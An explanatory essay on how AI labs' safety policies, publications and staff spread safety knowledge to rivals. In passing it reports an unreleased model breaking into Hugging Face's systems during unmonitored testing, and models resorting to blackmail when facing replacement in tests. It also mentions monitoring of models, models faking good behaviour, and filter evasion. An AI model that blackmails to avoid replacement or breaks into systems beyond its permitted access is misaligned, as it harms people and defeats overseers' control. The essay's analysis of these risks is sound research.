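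But a lab can have a safety policy and still fail to monitor a dangerous model. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had published its framework two and a half years earlier, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. A rival that copied this routine would need a similar increase in computing power, whereas copying the framework takes almost no resources.

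The staff behind a policy can also change while the text stays the same. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Outsiders can check deadlines more easily than routines, and labs have missed several. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. xAI had also promised to finish its draft safety policy within three months but took six. A late report doesn't prove that a lab skipped the tests, but until it appears, readers can't use it to judge a model that is already on sale.

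Independent graders have mostly assessed the policy documents. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve policies against risk-management standards from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A lab that had adopted the best existing practice from each of its rivals would have scored 52 per cent. Even the highest-scoring lab had therefore left many published practices unused, although all the policies were free to read.

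A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard it is to judge whether a lab is following its safety policy, even when the policy is public. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong cyber skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

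### Exceptions for when rivals fall short

Labs now also share a way of relaxing their policies. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to apply whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

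In February 2025, Google DeepMind stated in its policy that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully.

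The frontier safety policy took eight months to reach both of Anthropic's main rivals, and the broad exception took six months. The labs may have developed the exception independently, since they all faced the same competition.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. The new version also turned some of the most costly safeguards, such as protecting model weights against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy set strict future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals fell short. The new one sets weaker safeguards, which Anthropic adds to if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built.

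Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that a careful lab which paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

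People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to relax key commitments if others didn't match them, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it hadn't. A critic replying to him on the forum LessWrong could not recall any Anthropic employee ever describing the commitments as conditional on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the change but thought it was better to break a promise openly than to do so silently.

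Williams and Freund came round to a fairly positive view of Anthropic's revision, but they worry about its effect on other labs. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic, by contrast, now issues a risk report every three to six months and grades itself against a public list of safety goals.

The clearest change at a rival since then was in the opposite direction. OpenAI tightened its routines in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and began to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was still drafting the new rules in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November it had cut off live internet access during frontier training and required a review before a model moved from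 research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI therefore changed its routines before it finished writing the new rules, and its own accident seems to have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did in either direction.

Anthropic's policy also has a clause that could spread good practice. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at a similar cost. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. The clause was still in force in December 2026, in version 3.4 of the policy. It depends heavily on disclosure, because Anthropic has to know about a safeguard to match it.

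### When the law requires a policy

Within three years of Anthropic's first policy, legislators had begun to make the voluntary practice mandatory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newest of these laws.

| Law | What large developers must produce | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office; a public summary where it is needed to deal with the risk | August 2025 |
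| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a public report with each new model; incident reports to the state within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework; incident reports to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The EU code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. The state laws are mandatory for the developers they cover. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

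California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its own framework broke only a promise, but now it breaks the law. The lab still writes the framework, though, and while it must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, the law doesn't specify how strict they must be. A lab can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

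This gives labs a reason to keep ambitious promises out of their legally binding documents. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover California and EU law, while its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar Frontier Compliance Framework. Neither company has said that it separated the documents to limit its liability, and keeping track of several legal regimes is reason enough to do so.

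A duty to publish will probably do more to spread safety policies than the know-how behind them. A lab that reads a rival's framework learns which dangers the rival tests for and roughly where it sets its risk thresholds. It doesn't learn the test questions or how many weeks skilled staff spent trying to draw out a model's hidden abilities. Labs may also remove trade secrets from what they publish. The EU framework and California's incident reports go to officials, so rivals may never see them.

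Voluntary reports can be more useful to a rival. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 70 pages to a single danger, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company, how it evaluates those monitors and where they fall short. An engineer at another lab could learn something from the appendix about building a similar system, even with some details removed.

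Illinois's audits might also spread know-how between labs. An auditor who inspects several developers will see which routines work, and could press a weaker lab to adopt a stronger lab's practices without revealing their source. Accountants and safety inspectors spread good practice in much the same way. This is only a guess, since the first audits are not due until 2028.

### The race to the top

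Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can improve its rivals by competing with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the aim of this "race to the top" is to show that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. He also expects leading developers' safety advances to spread to other companies eventually, according to *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家.

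OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within eight months of it, and Anthropic says the principles behind these policies informed laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's example may have encouraged other labs to adopt such policies, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. METR was promoting the idea to everyone, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges METR's proposal as a source. The British government was also asking labs for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its own summit. Anthropic counts rivals' classifiers against biological weapons as another success, but OpenAI was probably already working on its own monitor.

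Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that this part of its plan failed. Its tests for biological risk gave ambiguous results, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. This kind of uncertainty makes it hard for a lab to convince a competitor that its model is dangerous.

Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about September 2026, thinks the company's attitude to its rivals is a deeper problem. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic believes it is more likely than its competitors to do good, which implies that helping the world means keeping Anthropic ahead. This makes it easier to justify relaxing a safety principle that would slow the company down, as he thinks happened when Anthropic ended its pause commitment. In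 his view, Anthropic also has a motive to think badly of OpenAI, because the more it trusts its rivals, the weaker its case for racing them.

The distrust then makes others less likely to follow the example. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes a later passage of the letter, in which Zarkesh argues that it is difficult to lead people by example after alienating them. He complains that Amodei was dismissive of an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. In the letter, he calls OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses an olive branch, because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

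Zarkesh used to work at Anthropic and has talked to hundreds of people in and around the industry since he left, but he gives no example of a lab refusing a safety practice because it came from Anthropic. It also counts against his view that OpenAI published a similar policy within three months of Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it took safety too lightly. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency.

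His argument is stronger for practices that work only if rivals follow them too. He is mainly concerned with an agreement to slow the development of more capable models, under which each lab would have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the deal when the rules were unclear. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down too, and on 30 November 2026 he disclosed that Anthropic was delaying a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay is much harder for other labs to copy than a policy document, because a lab that matches it gives up some of its competitive position and has to trust Anthropic not to resume first.

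## What do labs publish, and what do they hold back?

Rivals can use a published paper without trusting the lab that wrote it or giving anything in return. Publication should therefore be the easiest way for a safety insight to spread, if the lab that has it decides to publish.

### From open publication to selective disclosure

In the 2010s, companies such as Google and OpenAI published much of their AI research. OpenAI made a well-known exception in February 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper on the model but withheld the parameters of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released those versions in stages, the last in November. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and published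 their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

The students could do this because OpenAI had described its method. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. Its report was about 100 pages long but left out the model's size and design, its training data, the computing power used to train it and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. The report also included a system card of about 60 pages, so a rival could learn far more from the report about safety than about capability.

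Secrecy about training has since become normal. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry that withholds key information. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. Many younger companies never published much. More than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion have never led a scientific paper, according to an analysis that *Science* covered and the blog Roughly Daily quotes.

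### Practice at the leading American labs

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts that the new rules made it harder to publish both commercially valuable techniques and work that exposed weaknesses in products. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed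 to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

That same week, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on the safety of human-level AI, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030 (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). Later that month, it released a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that was only six pages long (Fortune, 2025). DeepMind seems more willing to write about the dangers of AI in general than about the faults of a product it is selling.

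Rivals usually take about six months to match a leading model's scores, so the six-month embargo could protect a capability insight for most of its useful life. If a safety paper came under the same embargo, rivals would release several new models before they could use its findings.

Secrecy also hurts the lab, because many researchers want to publish. In mid-2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki Data, which compiled these figures, told Nolan that the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned better pay elsewhere and low morale, so the effect of the rules alone is uncertain.

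Meta made a similar change in 2025. Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information that work from FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab, would have to go through an additional review before publication. Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to the company's products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish capability research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI, but aims to release a steady stream of safety research. Withholding capability research also benefits Anthropic commercially, so it reveals little about the company's motives. Publishing safety research reveals more, because a useful safety method can help a competitor. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent employee said in late 2023 that Anthropic published safety research even if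 this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another senior researcher later gave much the same account, adding that teams weigh how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up.

Accounts from two people who have worked at OpenAI suggest that the safety work it holds back is mostly about practical risks. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that OpenAI didn't publish most of what they did. He had mostly seen work on risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Rauno Arike asked why labs kept such work to themselves in a forum thread that now has the unrelated title *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?* Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered that the company published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival),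 though there wasn't much of it. He agreed that the unpublished work was mostly about practical risks.

The main disagreement is about pressure from OpenAI. Gao had never met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to existential risk, but Steven Adler, who had left the company, had met it on several projects. Gao then acknowledged that OpenAI had probably blocked other people's work and that he might have been lucky. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former policy researcher who said that approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. But a former member of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, said the team had been mostly free to publish. These few accounts, from different teams and years, can't show what share of its safety work OpenAI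 withholds, but they suggest that a researcher's freedom to publish depends on the subject and the team.

Labs can also limit what outsiders publish about them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported that both labs were still seeking strict control over publication until at least 5 October (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The labs feared that evaluators working inside a lab could expose trade secrets or take them to a rival.

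Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. If evaluators can't explain a safety problem without revealing how a lab trained its model, protecting the capability insight also keeps the safety insight from rivals.

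### DeepSeek publishes its training methods

DeepSeek does nearly the reverse of Anthropic. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, it disclosed the model's size (671 billion parameters), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). It also explained how it saved computing power by doing much of the arithmetic at low precision. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek was similarly open about how it had trained a model to reason.

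DeepSeek's paper on R1 contained very little about safety. One of its few specific remarks was that safety training had made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and that R1 would have scored over 70 per cent without it. A rival could learn from this that safety training had lowered R1's accuracy on the test, but not how to do such training better.

The version that *Nature* published in September 2025 included much more, such as a comparison of R1 with other models on safety tests. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher with the company's filter switched on. *Nature* reported that DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments, so the lab evidently had more to share than it first published.

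DeepSeek's openness limits what other labs can keep secret. If five labs know a training trick, one can publish it even if the other four don't. A lab that is behind has less to protect and may gain users and recruits by publishing, so it is a likely source of such disclosures. The same reasoning applies to safety, but a lab with few safety researchers has fewer safety insights to publish.

### Counting safety papers

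The best-known count of the labs' safety papers is a 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues, which covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related titles and a first author at one of the three. Their first version missed some relevant papers because of a programming error, and even the corrected data may have large gaps. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the survey missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers.

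In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of safety research that included reliability. They found 1,178 such papers, about 12 per cent of the 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that arise once people use the models. Rivals may therefore learn least about the failures a lab discovers from its own customers.

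The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind had a connection to 107 of these, OpenAI to 74 and Anthropic to 51. These counts are weak evidence of which lab is more open, because DeepMind is much older and larger than Anthropic, and Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on its own websites.

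*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of each lab's publications that concerns safety. It used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. However, the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries much of its safety research. DeepMind also publishes work on subjects such as biology, which lowers its safety share without reflecting how open it is about language models.

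Even a perfect count of publications wouldn't settle whether labs are more open about safety. Suppose that in one year a lab publishes 40 of its 50 completed safety projects and 10 of its 950 completed capability projects.

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects completed | 50 | 950 |
| Projects published | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the lab's publications | 80% | 20% |
| Share of such projects that the lab publishes | 80% | About 1% |

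The last row shows the comparison that matters. Outsiders can count the 40 and the 10, but they don't know the 50 or the 950.

### Do labs hoard safety research?

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety results private for commercial gain. A lab may do this because it wants to be the only one that corporate customers consider safe, because it hopes for stricter laws, or because it wants to hide methods that are too expensive to use. It might also wait to publish until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit, though the essay acknowledges that a rival could publish the same result first.

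Avoiding embarrassment is a more immediate motive for withholding findings. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced replacement by another model. Many news articles presented this as a fault of Claude in particular. The next month Anthropic published further tests in which models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek also blackmailed people. Anthropic received most of the bad publicity after disclosing a problem that its competitors shared, which gives other labs a reason to keep such findings to themselves.

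Labs may also leave safety work unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next model. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody thinks are worth a paper, although together they may matter. Gao said that OpenAI values putting safety measures into its products more than writing about them. The person who made the hoarding argument thinks that reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work.

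DeepMind reportedly held back a paper that its researchers had already written, which a shortage of time can't explain. Adler's account of resistance at OpenAI also suggests a reason other than lack of time. But this evidence mostly concerns findings that would make a company look bad. There is much less evidence that AI labs hoard effective safety methods, and the clearest case of companies treating safety knowledge as a competitive asset comes from self-driving cars.

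If researchers lack time to write polished papers, labs could publish short, rough notes instead, but a quicker format won't help if a company's lawyers or publicists are stopping a paper.

### Good reasons to withhold some of it

Some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers who were studying how models work, partly for the sake of safety, described induction heads, parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year a Stanford-led team used tasks based on this finding to design H3, a language model architecture meant to handle long texts more efficiently than the transformer. A lab might reasonably hold back a finding like this because it worries about the pace of AI progress, but it might also do so to keep the improvement for itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell the motive.

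Other results could help attackers. Criminals can use a published method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, and a detailed description of a filter can help them evade it. The risk varies with the subject. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private.

Another worry is that published research will influence future models, because labs train them on text from the internet, including papers about how AI systems deceive their developers. The researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that models come to behave as such texts describe. One commenter in Arike's thread wondered whether a paper on models that fake good behaviour would make later models less likely to write their true thoughts in a supposedly private scratchpad.

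The general idea has some experimental support. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding text about misbehaving AI to a model's training data made the model behave worse. But adding text about well-behaved AI lowered its misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, which suggests that labs can counteract the problem without suppressing research. They can also filter papers about misbehaving AI out of their training data. Turner doesn't ask pessimists about AI to stop sharing their views, and doubts their silence would make a difference among trillions of tokens. The risk that models will learn from published text seems a weak reason to withhold a whole paper, though it may be a good reason to keep the exact text of a test off the internet.

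### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging such cases by comparing how much a publication would help people who want to misuse a technology with how much it would help people trying to prevent misuse. The table lists their main factors as questions.

| Question | Favours publishing | Favours withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | They could discover it or learn it from each other | Only a few specialists could discover it |
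| Could attackers use it? | They would need other skills and a lot of money | The paper contains all they need |
| Do defenders already know about the problem? | No, so the paper would alert them | Yes, so the paper would add little |
| Would more people work on a defence? | Many | Few |
| Is an effective defence possible? | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is fundamental |
| Can the defence spread cheaply? | One central update protects everyone | Many people must each replace something |

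Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every lab reasoned like this, none would hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Publishing a software flaw usually does more good than harm. A company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, so researchers warn the company first and publish afterwards. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, so publishing the method helped burglars more readily than landlords.

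Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed arguments for openness from computer security, where defence is unusually easy. Six years later, the comparison works better for some models than for others. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, its developer can change the filters for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The same publication could therefore be fairly safe for users of a closed model but dangerous for users of an open-weight one.

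The test clearly favours publishing a finding such as emergent misalignment. Someone who wants a toxic model can already train one on toxic text, so attackers gain little, while developers learn how to avoid creating one by accident. The test favours more caution about publishing the exact rules of a biological-weapons filter. Labs can also release results without code, or show the details only to other researchers. Since only a few companies run the most capable models, warning them privately could give defenders much of the benefit of publication at less risk.

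But the test has no rule for weighing the six answers, so two careful people could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions. It also leaves out the general benefits of open science. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse, while much AI safety research is about accidents and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, where there may be no human attacker.

### Can rivals reproduce what labs publish?

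The leading American labs probably publish a larger share of their safety insights than of their capability insights. Anthropic has an explicit policy of doing so, and OpenAI was more open about o1's safety training than about its reasoning. This conclusion is based on policies and examples rather than a count. DeepSeek's papers show that the pattern doesn't hold for every lab. Findings about a lab's own products may also be nearly as hard to publish as its training methods.

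A publication is more useful to a rival when the data and code come with it. Betley and colleagues released the data used in their emergent misalignment experiment, so other researchers could repeat it directly. OpenAI published its paper on deliberative alignment without the training data, so a university team had to create its own to partly reproduce the method. Capability papers have similar gaps. DeepSeek withheld R1's training data and code, and within days Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild them.

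Most published safety methods give a skilled team enough detail to build something similar, but not enough to confirm that it works as well as the original. A frontier lab can often fill the gaps with its own data and staff. A lab with neither may lack the small engineering improvements that seemed too minor to include in the paper.

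## What travels when researchers change jobs or talk to each other?

A lab that can't find those small improvements in a paper can hire someone who knows them. A researcher who has worked on a safety filter at one company remembers which versions failed, even if nobody wrote the failures down. Friends at different labs can also share some of this knowledge.

### Evidence from the chip industry

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) tested whether engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. They traced where later patents citing important semiconductor innovations came from, and followed the holders of major patents from one employer to another. Citations clustered close to the original innovation only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and the movement of engineers between firms influenced how much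 knowledge spread locally.

This helps explain the earlier finding that inventors tend to cite their neighbours. Being near a rival may matter largely because engineers can change employers without moving house. But a firm that hires a rival's engineer has often already decided to work on the rival's technology, and would have cited some of the same patents anyway.

Different kinds of knowledge within an industry can also spread differently. Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge about designing chips spread locally, while knowledge about manufacturing them showed no such pattern. Perhaps chipmakers everywhere learned about manufacturing from the same equipment suppliers. Safety and capability insights could differ similarly, but the thesis doesn't indicate which would spread more locally.

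Silicon Valley's reputation for job-hopping also seems to be deserved. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, compared college-educated men in its computer industry with similar men in other computer clusters. Using monthly survey data from 1994 to 2001, they estimated that working in Silicon Valley raised a man's chance of changing employer in a given month by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average monthly rate of about 2 per cent. Over a year, that means more than one man in four changing employer, rather than roughly one in five. Other computer clusters in California had similar rates, which may be partly because the state refuses to enforce non-competes.

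The study measured the movement of people, not ideas. Fallick and colleagues thought job-hopping mattered mainly because it moves talent and resources to the firms with the best innovations. If so, job-hopping could strengthen firms that are already strong as well as help weak ones catch up.

### Who moves between AI labs

Two companies have published figures on staff movements at the leading labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database covers more than 650 million professionals, calculated how many of the people each lab hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, whose analysis Nolan reported in August 2026, compared hires with departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

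| Lab | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

A high number of hires per departure can mean that a lab is growing fast. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 27 per cent at DeepMind. Where people go when they leave matters more for the spread of knowledge. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three rivals: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

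The flow of staff between two labs can be very uneven. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire's researchers expected some of this imbalance, because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. Still, at those rates Anthropic would have learned much more from its rivals' former engineers than its rivals learned from Anthropic's.

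Money can quickly change where researchers move. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence unit, and Mark Zuckerberg often personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, Axios reports. A researcher who moves from one lab to Meta and then to a third can bring the third lab information about two rivals.

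The largest moves of 2026 mostly involved people known for capability research. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-invented the transformer, went to OpenAI. Within a day of that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to start Discovery Loop. OpenAI also hired three executives from the start-up Thinking Machines, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*.

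Cat Wu, who had led the product side of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI in November 2026. She was one of three senior people to leave the Claude Code team within two weeks, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

These figures come from public information such as online career profiles, so they miss people who keep their jobs private. Zeki also excludes managers and executives. More importantly for comparing safety and capability, none of the published figures separates safety researchers from everyone else.

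### Where safety researchers have gone

The most important move in AI safety was probably when a group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had helped develop RLHF, and Chris Olah had led OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic soon published research on both subjects. But Brown had also led the paper on GPT-3, and other founders had worked out how models improve with scale. The same people brought both safety and capability knowledge to the new lab.

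In 2024 OpenAI lost many more safety researchers. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that about half of the staff working on AI's long-term risks had left. Several of those who left joined Anthropic. The table shows some of the best-known moves since the company's founding.

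| Date | Person | Move | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Overseeing models smarter than their supervisors |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | Alignment |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Left OpenAI, then joined Thinking Machines | Safety systems for products |
| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | The written principles behind Claude's character |
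| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic | Models' responses to users in distress |

Leike's move comes closest to showing a line of safety research changing labs. According to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*, he planned to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Weak-to-strong generalization tests whether a weaker model can train a stronger one without holding it back. His team at OpenAI had already published on weak-to-strong generalization, so Anthropic could have read the main results. By hiring him and some of his former colleagues, Anthropic also got people who knew which approaches had failed and what to try next.

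Vallone brought a more practical kind of experience. At OpenAI she had built a team that worked on how models should behave, including when users become emotionally dependent on them. She had also helped develop training for rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules. Another lab that read a description of those rules wouldn't necessarily learn which ones users tried to get around, or which ones made the model unpleasant to talk to.

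For Anthropic and OpenAI, these moves partly spread safety knowledge and partly gathered it in a few places. OpenAI kept its papers and code, so it lost less than Anthropic gained, but it did lose people who could explain and extend the work. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF while at OpenAI and DeepMind later joined Anthropic.

When a researcher moves from one strong safety team to another, the number of labs with a skilled safety team hardly changes. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 40 people who know how to test a model for deception, and Lab C has none. If ten people move from A to B, B's team becomes much stronger, but C still can't run the test. If one person moves to C instead, C has at least some chance of running it. Most of the well-known moves have been like the one from A to B. Capability researchers seem to have spread more widely, since they have also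 founded or joined many new companies that train models.

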